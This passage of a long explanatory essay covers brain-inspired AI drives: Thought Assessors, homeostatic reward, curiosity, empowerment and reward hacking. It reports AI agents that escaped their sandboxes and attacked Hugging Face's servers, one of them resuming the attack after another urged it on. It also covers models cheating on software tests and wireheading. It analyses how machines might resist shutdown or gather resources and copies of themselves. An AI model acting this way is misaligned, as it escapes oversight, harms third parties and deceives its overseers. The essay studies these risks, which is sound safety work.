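The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. A child who got rewards only from food and comfort would still have a reason to please the adults who provide them. Byrnes doesn't count this good behaviour as ethical motivation, and it would probably stop when it no longer brought rewards. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice and carry out elaborate plans, but don't care about honour or justice. He bases this partly on people he has known. If he is right, general intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives, and engineers could build an AGI without them.

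Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into a learning part and an older part with goals. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a machine modelled on the cortex alone should not be dangerous because, like a map on a table, it has no goals. Byrnes replies that a useful machine will need a steering subsystem too, and that the machine's safety depends on what the designers put in that subsystem. For example, a company might choose a reward for increasing its bank balance, which would work well until the machine became capable enough to hack the bank's website.

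### How can a circuit reward what it cannot recognise?

If all motives begin in the steering subsystem, that subsystem has to respond to things it can't represent. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a political remark that implies he is stupid. To feel hurt, he has to understand the remark, the political issue and the implication, and all that knowledge is in his cortex. But in his theory, the hurt depends on a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which has no concept of Rita or politics.

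Genes can't wire the relevant cells to this circuit in advance. The brain can learn the connection only if some part of it produces a signal that shows whether a guess was correct, so a theory that relies on learning has to explain where that signal comes from. Byrnes treats this as a symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. Byrnes admits that his theory may be unable to solve it, in which case the theory is wrong.

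### Thought Assessors

Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. They belong to the learning subsystem, and he expects most of them to be in the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular action of the steering subsystem, such as triggering goosebumps, tears or flight. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who explains the theory in Asterisk, says there may be hundreds or thousands of them. One Thought Assessor predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, much as a value function does in reinforcement learning.

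The process has four steps:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat a slice of cake. The thought is a pattern of activity across many cells.
2. Each Thought Assessor receives signals from some of these cells and makes its prediction, for example that the mouth is about to water.
3. The steering subsystem receives the predictions and combines them with information from its own senses and the rest of the body. It then reacts, by starting salivation, for instance, and by strengthening the thought or suppressing it.
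4. The steering subsystem sends each assessor a signal for what the prediction should have been. The assessor strengthens the connections that would have improved its prediction and weakens those that made it worse.

Genes can specify which pathway carries the prediction of salivation, so the steering subsystem can work without the concept of cake. It needs only a fixed set of predictions whose meanings stay the same throughout life. Having many predictions also lets it react differently as the body's state changes. Someone with nausea can find the thought of ordering a cake for next week unpleasant, because the thought leads to a prediction of eating.

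#### An example: learning what is funny

Many biologists think laughter evolved to signal that a mock attack is only play. Marblestone describes Byrnes's proposal that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the danger is serious. He adds that researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. A baby can therefore laugh at being tickled without learning to.

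Suppose a father always growls before he tickles his daughter, and that they usually play in the kitchen. Her laughter assessor has one connection from the cells that represent the growl and another from those that represent the kitchen, both starting at a strength of zero. Its prediction is the sum of the strengths of its active connections. After each event, it adds half of the prediction error to the strength of each active connection.

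| Event | Prediction | Laughter | Error | Growl strength afterwards | Kitchen strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growl and tickling in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen only | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Growl and tickling in the kitchen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen only | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

If these events keep alternating, the growl's strength approaches 1 and the kitchen's approaches 0. A real assessor would have far more inputs but would sort useful from useless ones in a similar way. The girl soon laughs at the growl, before her father touches her. Earlier cues, such as the way he creeps towards her, can then become linked to laughter too.

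As she grows up, she learns about subtler kinds of danger, including embarrassment and confusion. At a dinner party, she may laugh when a remark that sounded like an insult turns out to be a joke. According to Byrnes, the circuit in her hypothalamus still responds to slight danger in a safe setting, but her Thought Assessors have learned to recognise many more such situations.

#### Where the first lesson comes from

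The assessors need something to learn from, and for laughter, tickling provides it. Byrnes suggests a similar account of why small children fear strangers. An inborn detector responds to any adult and triggers fear unless the Thought Assessors predict safety. At first the assessors have no prediction about a new visitor, so the child is afraid, and the assessors learn to predict fear. But if the visitor stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the prediction changes. By the next visit the child is relaxed, although the fear circuit has no representation of this visitor.

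An inborn detector can also train the brain to recognise the wrong thing. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a noticeable object, normally its mother, and afterwards follows it around. Goslings separated from their mothers have fixed on boots and boxes. Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the midbrain trains one assessor to recognise whatever looks roughly like a mother, and that the training then stops for good. The gosling can then recognise an individual that its genes could not have described, but if it has fixed on a boot, later experience doesn't correct the mistake. Byrnes offers both accounts as exercises in how such circuits might work, and says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply.

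Shame in front of an admired scientist is harder to explain than laughter, because the steering subsystem can detect a tickle but has no comparable signal for another person's opinion. Byrnes proposes that people briefly and involuntarily feel an echo of what the other person seems to feel, which he also uses to explain sympathy and the wish for approval. If this echo is absent or too weak, Thought Assessors could still explain why people laugh at jokes, but not why they want respect.

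The strategy of using a simple detector to teach a harder concept doesn't depend on Byrnes's theory. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that learns concepts this way, though not motives. It starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion. The mover is often a hand, so these events provide labelled examples of hands. Once the model can recognise hands, it can use them and a face detector to learn to tell where someone is looking, because people tend to look towards hands.

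### Evidence from mice, songbirds and flies

Marblestone considers Byrnes's theory far from validated in its details, but cites several findings in its favour.

If evolution stored an animal's instincts in the steering subsystem, that subsystem should need many specialised kinds of cell, whereas a general learning system could reuse a few. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues published an atlas of the mouse brain that sorts cells into types by which genes are active in them and records where each type occurs. Marblestone reports that a disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that genes specify these regions in more detail than the cortex. But counting cell types doesn't show what the cells do. The same regions control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might require many kinds of cell even if none of them trained the cortex.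 Genes could also give the cortex inborn content through the connections between cells of the same type, which a count would miss.

The superior colliculus is better evidence that the steering subsystem has its own senses. According to Marblestone, it detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene, and perhaps before a young animal's cortex has learned what a face is. This shows that an inborn circuit can recognise some important things without the cortex. It is less clear how much the colliculus trains the cortex, since an animal can flee a looming shape without learning anything. Byrnes cites evidence, including Morton and Johnson's 1991 work, that a mechanism in the human brainstem turns newborns' attention towards faces. This mechanism would influence what the cortex learns by controlling its visual input, which is simpler than sending a separate correction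 to each of hundreds of assessors.

Songbirds suggest that the brain can generate rewards from internal comparisons. A young bird listens to an older tutor, remembers the song, and then practises it thousands of times without being given food for good notes. Marblestone reports that the activity of the bird's dopamine neurons tracks whether each note is closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as it has learned it. Its genes apparently supply the drive to match a tutor, but it learns the song itself from experience, so an inborn reward can depend on a learned standard.

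In Marblestone's interpretation, something like a Thought Assessor compares the bird's singing with the song it remembers. But song is a specialised skill, and evolution may have built a dedicated circuit for it. A bird that can compare two sounds doesn't necessarily have a general mechanism for attaching rewards to any concept it learns.

The simplest models of reinforcement learning use a single reward prediction error, but the fruit fly brain has many kinds of dopamine neuron. Marblestone reports that the brain's complete wiring map shows about 20, each sending signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body. Together they can register features of the fly's internal state and some external cues. A small brain can therefore train several parts of itself with different signals, as Byrnes's theory requires. But the wiring alone doesn't establish what each signal means. Humans and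 insects also last shared an ancestor about 700 million years ago, so 20 kinds of neuron in a fly are weak evidence for hundreds or thousands of assessors in a human.

### How much does the cortex inherit?

Thought Assessors solve a problem that exists only if the cortex starts without concepts. If people were born with a concept of another person in a predictable part of the cortex, genes could attach a reward to it directly.

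Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind has much inborn content. Byrnes names Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as likely opponents of his view. Researchers in their tradition hold that natural selection gave people many specialised mental mechanisms, each suited to a problem their ancestors faced. Cosmides and Tooby, for example, have argued for a mechanism that detects cheats in social exchanges. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. On their view, a newborn's cortex would resemble a model that already has useful abilities and only needs adjusting.

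Byrnes offers four kinds of evidence against them. He gives the most weight to how much he can explain about the brain and behaviour by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, as he has for years. He argues that a false assumption would probably have led to a dead end quickly, but he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because someone who assumed inborn content might also find satisfying explanations.

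Byrnes also points to the structure of the cortex, which is similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning. He argues that a single learning algorithm could produce all these abilities from different inputs, just as one type of artificial network can learn to write text or control a robot. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, and one study that Byrnes cites distinguishes 180 areas. He attributes the differences between areas to their wiring and the algorithm's settings.

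More evidence comes from granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Byrnes argues that their exact connections are probably random, because the genome, at less than a gigabyte, is too small to specify them all. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells. If the wiring is random, the meaning of the mixed signals can't be built into the cells that receive them and has to be learned. This is a good argument about the cerebellum and the fly's mushroom body, but it is weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have such granule cells.

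Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and that it gains this control gradually over the first year and beyond. On this view, the brainstem is responsible for the many useful things newborns do.

An apparently inborn ability counts against Byrnes's view only if it is real, the baby has not already learned it, and the cortex produces it. All three are hard to establish. Some well-known books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

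But these difficulties don't show that the cortex starts with no content. Inborn traits can appear long after birth, as beards and adult teeth do. Inborn knowledge in the cortex could appear at age two or at puberty, so studies of newborns would miss it. By then a child has learned so much that it would be hard to tell inborn knowledge from learned knowledge.

#### Learning below the cortex

The hypothalamus and brainstem also change with experience, so the other boundary is less sharp than the subsystems' names suggest. Byrnes gives three examples. After a mouse wins several fights, a circuit in its hypothalamus makes it more aggressive. Repeated dangerous shortages of salt raise a rat's normal appetite for it. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and can correct them when prism glasses shift an animal's view.

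Byrnes replies that a circuit can change without learning from scratch. The fight circuit resembles a counter in a computer program, which changes one number by a fixed rule. A learning algorithm adjusts perhaps millions of values and can find patterns that its designer did not anticipate. Byrnes guesses that aligning the maps in the colliculus takes about eight adjustable numbers. He accepts that intermediate cases could exist but has found few.

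Under this reply, his distinction still holds, but inborn drives can change over a lifetime. A mouse that keeps winning fights has a different motivational system from one that has never fought. An engineer who copied such a circuit would have to test the machine's behavior both on its first day and after years of success or deprivation.

### Training signals and lasting wants

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected the kind of training signals that the brain's steering subsystem provides. In Asterisk, he divides machine learning into architectures, which determine how a network builds complex patterns from simple ones; learning rules, which determine how it improves after an error; and training signals, which determine what counts as an error or a success. He argues that AI has substantially mastered the first two, but that training signals remain "deeply underexplored". In 2016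 he had already proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised signals, which train different parts of the cortex.

Developers of language models do put a lot of work into rewards, so the claim is more convincing about the variety of rewards than about the effort spent on them. A model mostly learns from predicting text and then from scores for its answers, whereas an animal may have separate signals for play, exploration, warmth and the company of others. It isn't clear that a machine needs such variety to become capable. A young animal has to learn to feed itself before it starves, while a developer can give a model far more data than any animal sees. Specialised signals may be more useful for giving a machine particular motives than for making it capable. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find which signals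 produce friendliness. He cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to a superintelligence.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) that AI safety should learn from how a small set of wants keeps lasting control over an animal's much larger cognitive system. He was responding to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environments and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the group should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another agent urged it to continue.

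Zador concludes that the agents knew the attack was wrong and did not care. Under his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. These definitions don't depend on whether the agents have feelings, and they fit Byrnes's description of sociopaths, who can answer questions about ethics but aren't motivated by it.

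By this definition, though, the agent that objected may have cared a little, since Zador reports that it returned to work only after another agent urged it on. It lacked a concern strong enough to survive that pressure. Byrnes's theory suggests one reason why an animal's wants are harder to argue away. The animal's steering subsystem keeps sending signals throughout life, and reasoning can't easily rewrite the circuits that produce them. For example, a hungry person who is persuaded to skip lunch still feels hungry.

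A machine with lasting drives would still need the right ones. An agent with a permanent drive to complete its task might have joined the attack without objecting, and another agent would have had more trouble persuading it to stop. Hunger is safer than such a drive in one respect, because it subsides once the animal has eaten.

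## Needs that can be satisfied, and curiosity

Hunger subsides because eating brings the body back towards a set level of stored energy, and eating far beyond that level makes an animal ill. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis, and the body regulates its temperature, salt and water in the same way. Other quantities, such as a company's profit, have no level beyond which more is worse.

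The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the danger of unlimited goals famous by imagining an AI that is built to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) gives a household example, in which a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness could get rid of every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Both machines cause harm because a little more is always better under their goals, not because they malfunction or hate anyone. Researchers who want to copy animals' needs hope that a machine with set levels for its needs would stop once it reached them.

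### Reward as a smaller distance from the set level

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn homeostasis into a reward function. Their model describes an animal's internal state as several quantities, each with its own set level. It combines the gaps between the quantities and their set levels into one number, the drive. An action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive. The simplest version squares each gap and adds the squares:

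drive = (food gap)² + (water gap)²

reward = drive before − drive after

If an animal is 2 units short of food and 5 short of water, its drive, or distance from the set levels, is 2² + 5² = 29. One unit of water reduces the drive to 2² + 4² = 20, which gives a reward of 9, while one unit of food would give a reward of only 3. The table shows the choices of an animal that always takes the larger reward and eats when the two are equal.

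| Step | Food gap | Water gap | Distance | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 29 | 3 | 9 | Drink |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 7 | Drink |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 5 | Drink |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Eat |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Drink |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Eat |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Drink |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Rest |

The animal drinks until it is no thirstier than it is hungry, because squaring makes a large gap more rewarding to reduce than a small one. It then alternates between drinking and eating, and stops when another unit of water or food would lose it one point. It needs no separate rule for switching or stopping. An animal that earned one point for every unit of anything would have no reason to switch or stop.

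Keramati and Gutkin show that an animal can't come out ahead by making itself thirsty and then earning reward by drinking, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Moving one unit away from the set level gives a reward of −1, and moving back adds 0.9, so the animal loses 0.1 overall. They prove that, with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set levels over time. Without discounting, gains and losses cancel, and a detour through dangerous states earns as much reward as the direct route.

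Their full model raises the deficits to higher powers and then takes a root of the sum, so one urgent need can reduce the reward for meeting the others. With fourth powers and a square root, for example, a unit of food earns a reward of 3 for an animal that is 2 short of food and not thirsty, but only about 0.3 if it is also 5 short of water. Real animals show a similar effect, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

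Digestion is too slow to guide learning, so in the model an animal estimates from taste how much something will help. This fits an old experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Taste supplied the reward, so they kept pecking when the water went into their mouths but didn't learn to peck when a tube delivered the same amount to the stomach. Water delivered by either route reduced their thirst, so when they received some by each, the total amount determined when they stopped. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to dopamine responses that vary with an animal's need for salt.

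Animals also act before a gap opens. In another experiment, animals received a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to warm themselves at the cue, and their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The model reproduces this because preventing a gap avoids the punishment that comes when one opens.

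### A need for company

Some social motives may work like hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their cagemates and later reunited them. The longer the separation, up to five days, the more time the mice spent interacting afterwards. One hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

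The team found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that control this. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet when a companion arrived. Switching these neurons on with light made mice that already had company seek more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the neurons make isolation unpleasant. The other group became active at reunion. Switching it on made isolated mice less eager for contact, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened. These reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and probably inhibit them. Hunger similarly has separate hypothalamic neurons for need and satiety.

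The circuit detects company mainly through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still behaved at reunion like mice that had been alone. Isolated mice were less eager for contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare one. The cloth quieted more than 90% of the recorded isolation neurons. A machine with a need for company could have the same weakness if its detector responds to something that only resembles company.

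The strength of the need for company varied greatly between strains of mice. Switching off the reunion neurons did not prolong contact, so other mechanisms may also produce satiety. The experiments show that the need builds up and subsides, but not that too much company is unpleasant in the way too much water is. The need may therefore have a point of satisfaction without a true set level.

### Is one number enough?

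Keramati and Gutkin's animal has several needs but receives a single number as its reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended single-number rewards in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. They argued that an agent maximising one reward in a rich environment would develop perception, language, social intelligence and eventually general intelligence, because all of these help it get the reward. They wrote that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

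Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. One of their reasons is that an agent that adds its rewards together using fixed weights will never choose some good compromises. Suppose one plan yields 10 units of food and no water, another yields 10 of water and no food, and a third yields 4 of each. Only the third keeps an animal alive. If food and water each have a weight of one half, the plans score 5, 5 and 4. Shifting weight toward food or water raises the score of the plan that supplies only that one, so the balanced plan never scores highest.

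Byrnes points out that a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. An agent whose reward is log(eating) + log(social status) would almost certainly spend time on both, because each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. Adding square roots has a similar effect, and in the example it gives each extreme plan about 3.2 and the balanced plan 4. Byrnes also argues that an agent has to choose between actions, as when someone deciding between the couch and the gym must weigh every consideration and reach one answer. Byrnes knows of no sensible way to do this without an overall measure.

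This answers the objection to fixed weights, but Vamplew and colleagues raise other objections. An agent with separate rewards can learn how its actions affect every objective, including those that don't currently matter, so it can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change. An agent that receives only the total reward must learn again. A single score also can't exactly reproduce some rankings, such as one in which safety always comes first, performance only breaks ties, and both can vary continuously.

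The two positions are largely compatible. In Byrnes's own theory, many Thought Assessors make separate predictions, and the steering subsystem combines them into an overall judgement. Separate signals help with learning, but choosing still requires a way to rank the options. The shape of the rewards matters more than their number for preventing runaway behaviour, because a machine with ten unlimited goals and fixed weights could still pursue one and neglect the other nine.

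### Tests of balanced needs in machines

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested whether existing AI systems can handle set levels, using agents in a small grid world with food and water. The agents included a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a standard model-free learner, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model. For comparison, the study also included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores on maps that changed between training and testing.

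| Task | Random moves | Best DQN version | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food near a set level | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water near set levels | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |

The DQN and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect at unlimited collecting but no better than chance at keeping a level. The DQN had about a million practice steps in each of 100 trials, so lack of practice doesn't obviously explain its failure, though GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task. When the map stayed the same, the best DQN improved to −72.9 on the single food level, still far below the rules. These totals show that the agents failed to learn set levels, but they don't show that the agents were greedy, because they don't distinguish eating too much from eating too little.

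*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) later removed the map and made overconsumption visible. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. At every step the model chose how much to consume and then received the new levels and its reward. Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one.

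In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for one quantity when it consumed 10 more, and soon afterwards 15, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was consuming 325 at a time and was 10,984 units above the target. In another task, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 10 units to divide at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. It began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave everything to one goal, which finished with 1,076 units while the other had 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably, although some trials still failed.

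Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that language models may fall back on maximising a single quantity when a task becomes confusing. Their simpler explanation is that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own earlier answers. The sequence 10, 15, 20, 25 fits this explanation well, as does a trial in which GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 units over and over for no benefit. Another possibility is that long repetitive tasks shift a model's internal state. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta connect this idea to a 2026 Anthropic study, in which Sofroniew and colleagues found that activity representing desperation made a model more likely to cheat on software tests it kept failing.

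The balanced-needs tests used two models from 2024, and the published examples are selected failures, without overall failure rates. The results provide little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The tests measured whether a model could follow a description of balanced needs, and a model trained on such needs might behave differently. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes such training.

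*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes setting a limit for each repeatable action. An office worker may have a use for five paperclips, after which each extra one costs more to make and store than it is worth. The proposed system keeps a database of how quickly each action loses value with repetition, and it refers unfamiliar actions to a person. The paper demonstrates the system on simulated paperclip production, where someone already knows roughly how many paperclips are enough.

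### Would a satisfied machine stop?

Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that a machine with target levels would do its work and then rest. If its task were to make 100 paperclips, it would make about 100 and stop. It would also have little reason to resist shutdown or new instructions, because its design would assume that targets can change.

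This argument is weaker for a machine that tries to make sure it stays at its set level. Suppose it has made its 100 paperclips and estimates a 1% chance that someone will take them all. Losing them would create a squared gap of 10,000, so the expected squared gap is 100. A lock that halves the risk reduces this by 50, a second precaution that halves it again reduces it by 25, and a third by 12.5. If each precaution uses resources that the machine values at 1 on the same scale, it stops after six. If precautions use almost no resources, perhaps because the machine can copy itself onto other people's computers, it has a reason to keep going.

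The same tendency appears in Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which an animal both acts in advance and avoids risk. For an animal 5 units short of water, a certain 2 units gives a reward of 16, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives an average reward of 12. Caution and foresight help animals survive, but they could lead a machine that plans years ahead to gather resources and stop people from interfering. Humans feel full after a meal, yet they have cleared forests and fought over farmland to avoid going hungry later.

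Pihlakas concedes part of this, accepting that building guarantees against future risks can be an unlimited goal. An AI with a very strong safety requirement might use the whole universe's resources to verify that it was safe, so the checking would need diminishing returns too. A need that the machine can barely affect causes a related problem. If one level is 100 units from its target, closing the gap by one unit earns 199 points, and the machine may neglect everything else for slight progress. Pihlakas answers that the machine must sometimes abandon such a goal.

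Designers could make the machine plan only a day ahead, make it ignore very small risks, or penalise it heavily for each resource it acquires. Each measure would also make the machine less useful, and the designers would have to get the details right. Needs that are satisfied at a set level remove the desire for ever more paperclips, but a desire for security can lead to some of the same behaviour.

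### Curiosity and the noise trap

Animals explore even when they have nothing obvious to gain. Keeping their needs at set levels would give them little reason to do this after a good meal. In 1953, the psychologist Robert Butler found that rhesus monkeys in a closed box learned to tell colours apart when their only reward was a view through a window. In a 2009 experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka, monkeys chose to learn early how much water they were about to get, although this didn't change the amount. The dopamine neurons that signalled expected water also signalled expected information.

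Human infants explore what surprises them. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed to pass through a solid wall. These babies then explored the car more than babies who had seen nothing odd did, and they tended to bang it on the table. Babies who had seen a car apparently float in the air tended to drop it.

An engineer can build a simple form of curiosity by rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s:

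curiosity reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp, which counts as 1, and the agent at first predicts 0.5. If its reward is the squared error and each attempt halves the error, the agent earns 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.02. The lamp soon offers little reward, so the agent tries something else. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 games and other simulated environments with no reward except curiosity. Many of the agents learned to play surprisingly well, partly because a player who survives longer sees more new scenes.

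If the lamp is replaced with a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5. That prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the agent receives a reward of 0.25, the squared error, each time it watches, forever. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control that brought up random pictures. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the maze's goal.

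Schmidhuber's later remedy was to reward improvement in prediction:

progress reward = earlier error − present error

The agent now gets a reward of about 0.19 and then 0.05 from the lamp, but none on average from the random screen, because it can't get better at predicting the screen. Infants may have a similar preference. Celeste Kidd and colleagues reported in 2012 that seven- and eight-month-olds were more likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very unpredictable.

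Even a progress reward doesn't ensure that an agent learns anything useful. Byrnes gives the example of Rule 110, a simple rule that generates endlessly complex patterns. A curious agent could simulate it internally and never pay attention to the outside world. He therefore suggests that a powerful AGI would also need a drive to pay attention to people and their language.

### Empowerment

Another proposed drive rewards an agent for keeping its options open. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment:

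empowerment = maximum of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S′) is the amount of information that each gives about the other, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of each action is fully predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. An agent that can step in four directions or stay still has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on open ground. In a corner it has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and in a cell where it can't move it has log₂ 1, or 0. Random noise that the agent can't influence adds nothing to empowerment, so this drive avoids the simplest version of the noise trap.

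People and animals seem to like having control. In 1969, Carolyn and David Rovee tied a ribbon from the ankles of two- to three-month-old babies to a mobile above the crib. These babies kicked much more than babies whose mobile moved regardless of what they did. The biologist Lee Kavanau found that captive mice would run in a motorised wheel if they had started it, but switched it off if he had. These findings fit a drive for control, although they don't show that brains calculate anything like the formula.

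Some researchers think a capable AGI would be almost impossible without such drives, because the world rarely rewards an agent for the many small things it has to learn. Byrnes agrees that some form of curiosity is probably necessary, but he doubts that empowerment needs to be a separate drive, since an agent that plans can work out for itself that having options is useful. Language models learn much of what they know from human writing, which reduces their need to explore, but an agent that had to discover new things would still need some reason to look for them.

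Neither drive includes any concern for people. A curious machine could learn a lot by finding out how a power grid fails. For a machine that maximised its own empowerment, being switched off would be like being locked in the cell, with no options left. Power is a useful means to many goals, but this machine would pursue it as an end, so it would have reasons to collect money and computers and to prevent people from restricting it.

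Pihlakas observes that a person's need for novelty can subside for a day and return the next. A similar limit on a machine's curiosity might help, since it would reduce how much the machine explored, but its designers would still have to give it other drives or firm restrictions to keep it from dangerous experiments.

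## Reward hijacking in animals and machines

The agent that stopped in its maze to watch random pictures was getting a reward meant to make it learn, but the pictures taught it nothing. This is reward hijacking, and researchers use several narrower terms for related failures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated natural stimulus | A cue that sets off an inborn detector more strongly than the natural one does | Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands |
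| Reward hacking | Earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend | An agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race |
| Wireheading | Reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward signal or its measurement | A program with access to its own score file changes the score to the maximum |
| Addiction | Continuing to take or do something at high cost, often despite wanting to stop | A smoker who has sworn to quit buys another packet |

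An exaggerated stimulus activates the detector for a natural cue, but it produces reward only if that detector is connected to the reward system. A gull chick may peck at an exaggerated beak by reflex, whereas a person eating sweets enjoys them.

People can give up a great deal for something without being addicted to it. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist David Redish (2021) gives the examples of oxygen, for which people would give up almost anything, and the poet Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing after Stalin had sent him to the gulag. Redish borrows a test from the philosopher Jerome Wakefield, under which a condition needs treatment if some system in the body is not doing what it evolved to do and society judges the result harmful. Heroin acts on receptors that signal pleasure and that certainly did not evolve to respond to heroin.

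The line between reward hacking and wireheading is blurred. In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class this as ordinary reward hacking, although the arm changed what the camera showed. They keep the distinction because the remedies differ. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a reward that better captures the task, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

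### Rats with electrodes

Wireheading takes its name from experiments on rats. James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had received a pulse through an electrode in its brain. He and Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the pulses itself, which it did energetically and persistently. They published the finding in 1954. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-rays showed that the tip of the electrode was in or near the septal area, and later mapping showed that lever-pressing was especially vigorous when it stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that passes through the hypothalamus.

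*Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats in other experiments chose stimulation over food and water, in some tests until they starved.

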